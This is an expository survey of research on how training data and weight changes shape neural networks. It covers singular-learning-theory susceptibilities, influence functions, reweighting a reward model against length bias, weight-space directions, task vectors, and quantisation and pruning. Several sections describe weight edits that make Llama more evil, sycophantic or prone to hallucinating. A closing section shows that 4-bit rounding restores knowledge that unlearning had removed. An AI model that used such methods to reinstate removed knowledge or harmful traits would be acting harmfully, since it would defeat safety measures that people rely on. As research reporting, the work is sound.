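Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, so according to singular learning theory, the one with the lower local learning coefficient has the higher posterior probability. To leading order, the odds in its favour are n raised to the power of the difference in coefficients, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, it is about 10,000 times as probable as the other. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise one algorithm's coefficient more than the other's.

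The researchers measured whole-model susceptibilities in 30 trained networks that ranged from pure counting to pure nesting. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. Based on the measurements, the researchers predicted that adding more of these strings would disfavor nesting. "Almost equal" strings also have one extra pair, either opening or closing, but closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for most of their length. Adding more of these was predicted to disfavor counting. Both algorithms reject both kinds of string, so the extra examples do not reveal which algorithm the researchers wanted.

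Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With extra "almost nested" strings in the training data, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted from the susceptibilities. Someone without these measurements might well have expected the near misses to teach a network to check nesting more carefully. Because the prediction was both surprising and correct, it is good evidence that the susceptibilities picked up something about the two solutions.

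However, only part of the predicted mechanism held. Estimates of the learning coefficient in 15 of the original networks showed that "almost nested" strings raised it for nesting and left it nearly unchanged for counting, as intended. "Almost equal" strings were supposed to raise it for counting, but they lowered it for both algorithms, and much more for nesting. The average score moved in the desired direction, but for a different reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order formula.

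To measure both algorithms, the researchers also needed networks that had already learned each one. A developer who has never seen the desired solution would have no such network to sample around.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

When the measurement is the loss on a single example, a susceptibility does the same job as an influence function, which estimates how extra weight on one training example would change that loss. The classical version is

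influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇φ is the gradient of the loss on the example of interest, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. It requires the inverse of H, which does not exist if some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. For large models H is also far too big to compute, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which replaces it with smaller blocks for separate layers.

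*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead uses −Cov(φ, ℓ), with weights sampled by SGLD. Kreer, Wu and colleagues show that for a quadratic loss, the leading term is the classical formula with γ added to the diagonal of H, a standard fix called damping.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining a small image classifier, with about two million weights, on many random subsets of its data and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error on larger datasets and did somewhat better on small ones. It consistently beat TRAK and GradSim, two methods that need less computation. On Pythia-14M it did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

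EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the image classifier. On the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster because it skips the compute-heavy preparation that EK-FAC needs. That comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, which favors the Bayesian method because its compute grows with every extra example. Retraining models of that size repeatedly would have taken too much compute, so nobody has confirmed that the faster estimates are accurate there.

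### A reward model with nine billion weights

Wang, Donoway and Murfet combined these ideas at a much larger scale in *Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-weight language model from Google, as a reward model on pairs of answers. Reward models often learn to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, because the better answer in the training data tends to be longer.

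The researchers used a benchmark that splits its questions into three groups. In Easy comparisons the better answer is also more elaborate in style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the worse answer is more elaborate. The researchers calculated how the average loss on each group would respond to extra weight on each of 74,508 training pairs. They then solved for weights that would raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained the model.

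Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on Easy ones fell from 87.6 to 73.6. The overall score barely changed, and the score on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. When the researchers weighted the pairs by answer length alone, the model overshot and did far worse on the separate benchmark, so the susceptibilities contributed more than a preference for short answers.

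The researchers also used the weights on the training pairs to find the cause of a side effect. Easy accuracy on harmless questions, which a model should answer, had fallen by 44.1 points. In 2,112 of the training pairs, the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was a much longer reply. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers reset these pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points.

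These changes were large. About 5 per cent of the pairs received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that the theory does not guarantee a useful result at this strength. The gain on Hard comparisons is also not a fully independent test, since the same benchmark supplied the target. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. SteerRM, an existing method that suppresses formatting features inside the model and needs no training, gained up to 13.2 points on a different reward model.

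The experiment shows that the covariance calculation can run on a model of this size and guide training. The researchers measured only losses on groups of questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether response vectors for individual components remain interpretable in a model this large.

They also reused the same weights to train other models. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with a different architecture. The weights must therefore reflect regularities in the training pairs that matter across Gemma models. The weak result for Llama suggests that the weights also depend on something the Gemma models share, such as their architecture or earlier training.

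## Moving all the weights along a chosen direction

Instead of adding random noise to the weights, a researcher can move them a short way along one chosen direction v, a list with one number per weight. The new weights are θ + tv, where θ is the original weights and t sets the distance. When t is small, each logit changes by about t times its slope along v. The same v and t always give the same response, so the researcher doesn't need to average over many random draws.

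Choosing v is the hard part, because a network with a million weights has a million independent directions, and a short step along most of them changes almost nothing. Researchers have taken directions from the path the weights followed during training, from curvature, and from differences between trained models. Many of their experiments move only some layers or some kinds of weight, so they fall between global perturbation and targeted editing.

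### Weight directions in image generators

The effect is easiest to see when the network's output is a picture. Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, worked with StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, such as a face or a car. Earlier researchers had edited these pictures by changing the random numbers, but Cherepkov and colleagues kept those fixed and moved the weights of one layer.

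One of their methods looked for the directions that change the picture most, as measured by LPIPS, a model that estimates how different two pictures look to people. This difference is at its minimum, zero, when no step is taken, so its curvature determines the effect of a small step. They therefore calculated the 64 directions with the highest curvature. In another method, they trained a second network to identify which of 64 directions had changed a picture, given the picture before and after the step. Training the directions together with this network favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

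A person then looked through the 64 directions and kept those with a clear meaning, such as changing the size of a car's wheels or the length of a nose. Steps in early layers changed the overall geometry, and steps in the last layers changed colours. Because the person chose directions after seeing their effects, the results show that some weight directions are interpretable, but not how common such directions are.

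With enough models, labels can replace this inspection. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) fine-tuned about 65,000 copies of another kind of image generator, each on pictures of a different artificial person. Each copy's fine-tuning produced a compact update of about 100,000 numbers. The paper reduced these updates to their 1,000 main patterns and found the flat boundary that best separated, for example, the updates for people with beards from those for people without. The beard direction is perpendicular to this boundary.

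Moving a new copy along such a direction changed the person in every picture it produced. Edits to gender, body weight and eye shape scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.72 for how similar the face remained. Requesting the same changes in the text prompt scored 0.39, 0.29 and 0.52. But a direction found this way also includes whatever tends to accompany the label. For example, the directions for "male" and "beard" overlapped, though the overlap shrank as the researchers added more models.

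### Directions from the training path

Training itself moves the weights mostly along a few directions. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, asked which inputs respond to a step along them. The networks were small transformers with about 290,000 weights that learned arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. Each input is a pair of numbers, a and b, from 0 to 96, which gives 9,409 possible inputs. The method has five steps:

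1. Record how the attention weights change at each of 20 successive training steps. Each change is a list of 131,072 numbers.
2. Use singular value decomposition to turn the 20 changes into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the movement each one accounts for.
3. Find the point in this order where the strength drops most sharply, which Xu calls the spectral edge. The directions before this point are the spectral edge directions.
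4. Move the attention weights along one of these directions by 0.5 per cent of their total length.
5. For each pair (a, b), measure how far the network's internal list of numbers moves after the last layer, and square that distance.

The result is a response field, a 97 by 97 table of how strongly the network responds on each input pair. To look for a pattern that depends on the sum, Xu averaged the field over all pairs with the same sum modulo 97, then split the resulting 97 numbers into waves of different frequencies. A wave of frequency 26 rises and falls 26 times as the sum goes from 0 to 96. Waves are a natural choice because Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that trained networks use them to solve modular addition. The concentration is the share of the total power in the strongest wave.

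| Task (modulo 97) | Inputs grouped by | Strongest frequencies, top three directions | Highest concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | Sum | 26, 26, 25 | 0.40 |
| a × b | Sum of discrete logarithms | 29, 29, 29 | 0.32 |
| a − b | Difference | 16, 6, 32 | 0.19 |
| a² + b² | Five different groupings | None dominant | About 0.15 |

Multiplication needs a different grouping because its pattern follows exponents. The powers of 5 modulo 97 include every number from 1 to 96. For example, 25 is 5², 28 is 5³, and their product, 700, leaves a remainder of 21, which is 5⁵. Replacing each number with its exponent, called its discrete logarithm, therefore turns multiplication into addition.

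This change of grouping gives the best evidence that the patterns are real. It raised the concentration for the leading multiplication direction from 0.054 to 0.32 but cut the concentration for addition to 20–30 per cent of its earlier value, so the discrete logarithm doesn't make every response look more orderly.

Xu compares the concentrations with 0.021, the share each wave would have if all were equally strong. That baseline is too low, because the concentration is always the strongest wave's share. If the 97 averages were random numbers, the strongest of the 48 waves would have about 0.09 of the power on average. The concentration for addition, 0.40, is more than four times that, but the values for a² + b² are barely above it. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than later ones, which Xu reports as a negative result.

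Even the clear patterns might come from the finished network rather than the chosen direction, because a network that computes with waves may respond in waves to almost any change in its weights. In the addition network, the top three directions had an average concentration of 0.29, modestly higher than the 0.18 for directions beyond the edge. Those directions beyond the edge also come from training, so random directions of the same length would be a better control.

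Xu did use random directions in another test, and found that a sparse autoencoder's features overlapped no more between leading directions than between random ones. The leading directions were also not specific to one head. The largest share of a direction in any one head was about 0.14, compared with 0.125 for equal shares across all eight heads.

An experiment by Xu suggests that networks may reuse these patterns across tasks. Since a² + b² equals (a + b)² − 2ab, a network could compute it from addition and multiplication. In a network trained on a² + b² alone, the strongest frequency was 17, and the concentration of the response at addition's frequency, 26, was 0.09. When Xu trained one network on all three tasks, the concentration of the a² + b² response at frequency 26 was 0.20.

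### When a small step misses an important direction

A network can depend heavily on a direction even if a small step along it barely changes the output. Xu found such a case in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), with a transformer that tracks how many brackets are open. After the network had grokked the task, a step along its leading direction left the output probabilities almost unchanged. But removing the top two directions from the attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.58, averaged over three runs, while removing two random directions had no measurable effect.

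Xu concludes that the network depends on where the direction points but not on the network's position along it. Weight decay, the training setting that shrinks all the weights, may explain the results more simply. It produced about 95 per cent of the movement along the leading direction at the moment of grokking. Because weight decay moves the weights straight towards zero, the leading direction probably lies close to the line from zero to the weights. A small step along that line only rescales the network slightly, whereas removing the direction deletes much of the weights. Removing a random direction deletes almost nothing, because the weights have almost no length along it. A fairer control would remove the same length in both cases.

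Xu studied a network that translates commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Weight decay accounted for 99.8 per cent of the weights' movement at grokking, and Xu found almost no task-related pattern in the network's response. A leading direction from the training path can therefore reflect the optimiser more than the task.

Larger networks also have these leading directions. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026), Xu found two in a model with 51 million weights trained on simple stories, and three in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million. These directions are harder to interpret because nobody knows which grouping of texts would correspond to the sum modulo 97. Xu says the critical test of the approach is extending it to tasks without a known structure.

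### Splitting the weights by curvature

The curvature of the loss can be used to choose directions without any record of training. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses it to separate the weights used to recite memorised text from those used for general skills.

They expected memorisation to lie in directions where the average loss is flat. Earlier work had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights stops the model from reciting it. But each example has its own sharp direction, so its curvature mostly disappears in the average. Suppose a thousand passages each have a curvature of 100 along a different direction. The average curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. If every passage also has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, the average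 there is still 1.

Merullo and colleagues approximated the Hessian with a method called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, it needs only the activations going in and the gradients coming back from the output side. From these it builds a set of simple matrices, each of which reads one pattern of input and writes one pattern of output. The estimated curvature of each piece is

curvature ≈ (average squared gradient on its output) × (average squared activation on its input)

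The original weight matrix is a weighted sum of these pieces. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, in the blocks of simpler units that follow the attention heads.

After the edit, the model could continue 3.4 per cent of a set of memorised passages word for word, down from 99.9 per cent. For a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. An existing method, which needs examples of the text it should remove, left 60 per cent of the quotations intact.

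Other abilities declined by very different amounts:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit could damage the model's arithmetic without changing its reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced recall of rarely mentioned facts the most. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on questions about countries' largest cities hardly changed.

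The average loss on ordinary text would have hidden most of this, since it rose by only 0.18 (perplexity went from 19.0 to 22.8). Flat directions by definition have little effect on the average loss, so the readout has to cover many separate abilities.

It is less clear that curvature is essential. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit that dropped the weakest parts of the weight matrices without using the data. It cut recitation to 3.0 per cent on the passages and 17.5 per cent on the quotations, with about the same perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had memorized some wrong labels. Both edits cut its reproduction of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, but the curvature edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, while the simpler one raised it only to 67.8.

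Merullo and colleagues needed memorised examples to decide which layers to edit, so the method still requires some labels. They also caution that flat directions may contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms as well as memories, possibly including those for arithmetic.

### Subtracting one model from another

Fine-tuning gives a direction directly. If θ_base are the weights before fine-tuning and θ_tuned the weights after it, the task vector is

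τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding and subtracting such task vectors. Adding ατ to the base model's weights gives the model more or less of the new behaviour depending on α, subtracting τ can weaken a behaviour, and adding two task vectors can combine two behaviours.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied this method to personality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on dialogues that showed a high or low level of each of five traits, such as agreeableness, which gave ten vectors. They added each vector at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0, and interviewed the resulting models with questions from a standard personality test. A GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

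The trait score correlated with the vector's strength at above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with only 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. The trait kept growing at strengths above 1, which go past the fine-tuned model, so the direction's effect extends beyond the path between two models already known to work.

Combining all five traits worked less well. The average correlation between strength and test score was 0.58 with plain addition and 0.65 with the best merging method. Describing the personality in the prompt gave 0.83. In a separate analysis of word use in the models' self-descriptions, the correlation was at most 0.30. Some of the apparent control may therefore be specific to personality questions.

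Making a task vector requires a fine-tuning run for each new behaviour, which activation steering avoids. A researcher averages a layer's activations over answers that show a trait, does the same for answers that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding this steering vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) turn such a vector into a permanent change to the weights.

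### From activations to weights and back

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Changing W by ΔW shifts the output by ΔWx. For most changes, the direction of this shift depends on the input. But if ΔW = srᵀ, where s and r are vectors, the shift is s multiplied by the number r·x. The output then always moves along s, and only the distance and the sign depend on the input.

Perin and colleagues use the steering vector, scaled to length 1, as s. They build r from the input directions to which W is most sensitive, and choose each direction's sign to agree with the average input. This guarantees that the average input moves towards the trait. The change ΔW has the same overall size as W, so one coefficient can set the relative strength of the edit in every layer. They apply the edit to the matrices that produce the attention heads' output.

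The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. For subtraction, the prompt told Llama to display the trait.

| Trait | Before adding | After adding | Prompted, before subtracting | Prompted, after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 63.3 | 95.4 | 0.5 |
| Hallucinating | 17.0 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 1.9 |
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 14.6 |

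General knowledge scores changed by at most about 0.2 points. For evil, a fine-tuned task vector reached a higher trait score, 95.6, but lowered the maths score from 77.1 to 60.0, while the new method lowered it only to 76.4. Subtracting the edits for all three traits at once left each trait's score below 2.

However, the edits were not as specific as their names suggest. Subtracting the hallucination edit alone also lowered the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. In Qwen 2.5, it lowered the evil score from 69.9 to almost zero. All these tests used prompts that asked for bad behaviour, so an edit that made the model less likely to follow such prompts could lower every score. On other benchmarks, scores mostly moved in the expected direction, but by much less. For example, accuracy on a test of moral judgement went from 50.1 per cent to 55.5 after subtracting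 the evil edit, and to 45.7 after adding it.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, go the other way, from a weight change to a steering vector. For a small weight change δθ, the activations h in a given layer shift by about

Δh ≈ (derivative of h with respect to θ) × δθ

This is the same first-order response, measured inside the network instead of at the logits. The shift varies across inputs, and its average over many inputs is a candidate steering vector. The correspondence between the weight step and the steering vector should be good when the step is small enough for the linear formula to hold and the shifts for most inputs point in similar directions.

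They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, using true and false statements. They took one gradient step on the task and calculated the average shift it caused in the activations. Separately, they built an ordinary steering vector from 80 labelled pairs. The cosine between the two peaked at about 0.58 in layers 19 and 20. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and unrelated directions in a space this large have a cosine close to 0. Adding the shift from the gradient step to the unchanged model's activations raised accuracy on new questions by up to 10 points, about as much as the ordinary steering vector did.

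The agreement depended on step size: it appeared at a learning rate of 0.0001, where a separate test had shown that the response was nearly linear, but broke down at 0.001. It was also shown for only one model and one task. In a noisier version of the experiment, where the vector came from random weight changes that had helped the model, a vector for OLMo-7B raised the score on its own task by 1.2 points and lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 17 points.

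### Why directions go out of date

A direction that improves a model now may not do so after more training, even if the loss is quadratic. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the gradient starts with equal components along both. With a learning rate of 0.05, each training step multiplies the first component by 0.5 and the second by 0.95. After ten steps the first has almost vanished and the second is still at 60 per cent of its starting value, so the gradient has turned by nearly 45 degrees. In a real network the curvature also changes during training.

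Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured this turning in a transformer with about 500,000 weights that had learned to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do modular addition. They trained it further on one task until it lost another, then retrained it on all four. At each point they found the task plane, the small set of directions containing most of the variation in one task's gradients. During 100 steps of retraining, the overlap between the current plane and the starting one fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. Full retraining brought accuracy on the lost task back to 0.30, compared with 0.10 when the weights could move only within the starting plane.

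In six further runs they fine-tuned compact updates to two small GPT-2 models and measured how much of the 50-step recovery lay in various sets of directions. The plane measured just before recovery contained about 15 per cent of it, the plane from before the forgetting under 2 per cent, and the first ten recovery steps 77 per cent. The 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because those ten steps are part of the 50-step recovery and nobody can know them without starting it.

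However, when Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko forced the GPT-2 models to recover within the fixed task plane, accuracy rose by 0.052, nearly as much as the 0.060 from unrestricted training. Within the directions of the first ten steps, it rose by only 0.012. Random steps gave the opposite ranking. They set the forced recovery aside as an artificial test, but it suggests that a fixed plane can contain a good solution even if ordinary training takes another route to it.

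This drift matters less for task vectors, which depend on where fine-tuning ended rather than on the direction the weights were moving at any one moment. Sun and colleagues could even add their personality vectors to a Korean version of Llama, because it had started from the same weights. The same vector would be meaningless in an independently trained network, where the weight in a given position may do something different.

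Because the directions drift during training, those measured at a single moment are accurate only for a limited time. In Xu's bracket network, the leading direction turned by 18 degrees from one window of training steps to the next, and the third by 52 degrees. Researchers studying a saved copy of a network should therefore measure its directions at that copy.

In larger models, it is uncertain whether a small task plane exists at all. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated how many directions a task's gradients occupied in Qwen models, then repeated the calculation with random vectors of the same length. In one test on a three-billion-weight model, the gradients occupied clearly fewer directions than the random vectors. In the seven-billion-weight model the two counts were almost the same, so the apparent plane could result from having too few samples.

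## Coarsening every weight: rounding, pruning and shuffling

Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-curvature parts of a model's weights and checked which abilities remained. A cruder approach is to discard one kind of information about every weight, such as its exact size, and see whether the model's behaviour survives. Engineers do this to make models smaller and cheaper to run, so many of the measurements come from their work.

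### What each change removes

Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (0.70, −0.23) and (0.04, −0.02).

| Change | First row | Second row | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarisation | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Signs |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.7, −0.2 | 0, 0 | Approximate sizes |
| Pruning half the weights | 0.70, −0.23 | 0, 0 | The largest weights |
| Low-rank truncation | 0.70, −0.23 | 0.04, −0.01 | The strongest pattern |
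| Shuffling sizes, keeping signs in place | 0.04, −0.02 | 0.70, −0.23 | Signs and the overall set of sizes |

Rounding, or quantisation, moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. In a simple scheme with N bits, Δ is the largest weight size divided by 2^(N−1) − 1. The largest weight size here is 0.70, so Δ is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1 for 4 bits and about 0.0055 for 8 bits. If weights are spread evenly between the multiples, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of Δ/√12, so 4-bit rounding resembles noise with σ = 0.029, except that it gives the same errors every time.

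Low-rank truncation keeps only the strongest modes of a matrix's singular value decomposition. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive its effect on a network's last layer. Truncation to k modes reduces the gap between the correct answer's logit and its closest rival by

Σ σᵢ (δ·uᵢ)(vᵢ·z), summed over the discarded modes i > k

Here z is the layer's input, σᵢ is the strength of mode i, and vᵢ and uᵢ are its input and output patterns. The vector δ picks out the difference between the two logits. A discarded mode therefore matters only if its input pattern is present in z and its output pattern separates the two answers.

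### Easy and hard tasks in a small network

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) applied all these changes except multi-level rounding to small image classifiers. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units and about 50,000 weights, and learned to distinguish two classes of image. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the easy task was 0 against 7 and the hard one was 7 against 9, because 7 and 9 look more alike. They also chose an easy and a hard pair from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They trained 100 networks for each task and did not retrain any after changing the weights.

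Before the changes, accuracy was above 98 per cent for every pair of digits. Binarising the weights reduced the hard-task networks' accuracy to about 50 per cent, which is chance, while the easy-task networks stayed fairly accurate. When Jankowski and colleagues tested all the digit pairs, accuracy barely changed for 0 against 3 but fell to about 50 per cent for 1 against 7.

Binarisation discards the sizes of weights, which makes tiny weights as influential as large ones. Suppose a hidden unit has two weights of size 1 and a hundred of size 0.01 with random signs, and every input is 1. The small weights typically contribute about 0.1 in total, because their signs mostly cancel. After binarisation they contribute about 10, while the two large weights still contribute at most 2.

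If this is the problem, deleting the smallest weights before binarising should help, and it did. As Jankowski and colleagues deleted more of them, the binarised hard-task networks stayed near chance and then improved abruptly. At some levels of pruning they beat the networks that had kept their exact weights. Deleting weights at random or deleting the largest first did not produce this recovery.

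Moderate noise also helped the binarised networks. Jankowski and colleagues added a random number between −a and a to each weight before taking its sign. A weight w smaller than a in magnitude then changes sign with probability (a − |w|)/2a, which is 45 per cent when |w| is a tenth of a. Larger weights never change sign. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level and fell to near chance once the noise was much larger than the typical spread of the weights. Directly flipping the signs of the smallest weights gave a similar gain.

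The noise repaired damage from binarisation, unlike the random noise that raises some pretrained language models' scores at full precision. The gain also suggests that the signs of the small weights were not purely random, since replacing purely random signs with new random ones would have made no difference on average. Jankowski and colleagues suggest that the disturbance suppresses noisy signs, and warn against concluding that the weakest weights are the most important.

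They then shuffled the weights in seven ways. Three shuffled the sizes but kept every sign in place, and the networks trained on easy tasks stayed accurate. The other four moved the signs, and accuracy fell to chance, even when every unit kept the same number of positive and negative connections. So the easy tasks depend on which connections are positive and which are negative, and hardly at all on the weights' exact sizes.

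The hard tasks did need the sizes of the weights. Shuffling the sizes while keeping the signs caused large losses. Across all digit pairs, the losses from shuffling had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses from binarisation. The hard task also needed more singular modes than the easy one, for which two were enough.

Jankowski and colleagues propose the loss of accuracy as a measure of task difficulty that works for any kind of data. This loss may mostly reflect how narrowly a network separates the two classes. A network that barely separates 7 from 9 will make mistakes after almost any damage, and the hard-task networks were also less robust to ordinary noise and pruning. The measure can be useful even if it doesn't show that easy-task and hard-task networks represent their tasks differently.

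### Whether training put the information in the signs

A network can depend on the signs of its weights even if training did not determine them. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found that the sign patterns of three trained networks, including a 1.1-billion-weight language model, were almost indistinguishable from coin flips. In a small language model they tracked through training, most weights kept their random initial signs. In further tests on models with about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger models.

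Training can therefore keep most of the initial signs and fit the sizes to those signs. Scrambling the signs would then ruin the network even though most of what it learned was in the sizes. A better probe would restore a weight's original sign only where training had flipped it.

Older experiments show that whether the signs of the weights are enough depends on the network and how it is trained. *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020) reports that training only the signs, with the sizes fixed at random values, worked at least as well as ordinary training. Signs can therefore hold a whole solution when training can change nothing else. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) combined the signs from an early point in ordinary training with the sizes from before training. In a deeper image classifier, this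 lost the benefit of the early training, although signs alone had been enough in shallow networks.

### Larger networks

Jankowski and colleagues also changed six layers of DistilBERT, one at a time. DistilBERT is a language model with about 65 million weights, and this copy had been fine-tuned to find names in text. Binarising the early layers badly damaged its score, while binarising the late layers had little effect.

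But the model also kept a reasonable score when they shuffled a layer's weights without regard to sign, a change that had reduced the small classifiers to chance. They attribute this to residual connections, which carry information around a layer as well as through it. If a model still scores well after a layer is binarised, the layer may store its knowledge in the signs of its weights, or the task may not need that layer much.

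A language model usually fails when the weights in every layer lose their sizes and keep only their signs. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) tested two published one-bit methods on Llama 3 models with one and three billion weights. Several perplexities rose above 100, a level at which a model is nearly unusable. This happened even though at least one of the methods, BiLLM, gives extra storage to the most important weights, according to *All for 1-Bit* (2026). Models trained with one-bit weights did much better, so signs are a poor summary of weights trained at full precision.

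Rounding to 4 bits is far gentler. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared it with pruning in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 76.8% |
| 4-bit rounding (GPTQ) | 61.4% | 71.6% |
| Deleting half the weights (Wanda) | 40.6% | 19.5% |

They conclude that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning. In their averages over several tests, the pruned model kept 84 per cent of its knowledge score and 40 per cent of its reasoning score. Part of the difference comes from the tests, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing scores 25 per cent. The pruned model kept 43 per cent of its MMLU score above that baseline, compared with 25 per cent of its mathematics score.

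Mathematics problems also need many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time. So a small, uniform loss of precision can look like selective damage to reasoning. The size of the loss also varies between models. The same pruning reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's mathematics score only from 86.7 to 75.8 per cent.

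### Shuffled and untrained networks as controls

A pattern in a network's weights, or in its response to a change, could come from its architecture, the distribution of its weight sizes or the training algorithm. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) designed a control for each. They divided each network's units into 12 groups, keeping as much connection strength as possible within the groups, and measured how much crossed between them. They repeated this on 50 copies of each trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer.

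The table gives the average share of connection strength that crossed between groups, for networks with four hidden layers. A lower share means more clearly separated groups.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, all weights kept | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Digits, 90% of weights pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Random images, not learned, pruned | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Random images, memorised, pruned | 72.9% | 76.3% |

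The share was 74 per cent in the pruned digit networks, compared with 85 to 87 per cent in untrained networks. Shuffling the pruned networks' weights raised it only to 76.5 per cent, so about four fifths of the apparent clustering comes from having few connections and a particular mix of weight sizes. The remaining fifth depends on where the weights are.

This smaller effect accompanies learning. It was absent when networks failed to learn random labels for 60,000 random images, and it appeared when they memorised labels for 3,000. But small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were no more clustered than their shuffled copies after pruning. The fully connected networks, when trained with a penalty on the total size of the weights, were much less clustered than their shuffled copies. The effect also disappeared when Filan and colleagues looked for two groups instead of 12.

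A response to a change in the weights also counts as learned structure only if controls like these lack it. Full shuffling is a weak control for some readouts because a shuffled network can no longer do its task, so almost any measure of its outputs will differ. Shuffles that preserve more, such as those that keep every sign in place, are stricter controls. On the easy digit task, one such shuffle left the network's accuracy nearly unchanged, which rules out the exact sizes of the weights as the source of its ability.

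### When rounding brings back forgotten knowledge

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book, without harming other abilities. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of unlearned models to test whether the knowledge had been removed. Models trained with unlearning methods that include safeguards for other abilities kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits.

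One test used BBC news articles. The scores measure how closely a model's answers to questions about the articles match the correct answers. The middle row shows one of the unlearning methods.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the articles | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Never trained on them | 33.1 | 36.0 |

The last row is the control, a model that had never seen the articles. Rounding barely changed its score, so rounding alone can't have produced the unlearned model's 21-point gain. The information must still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

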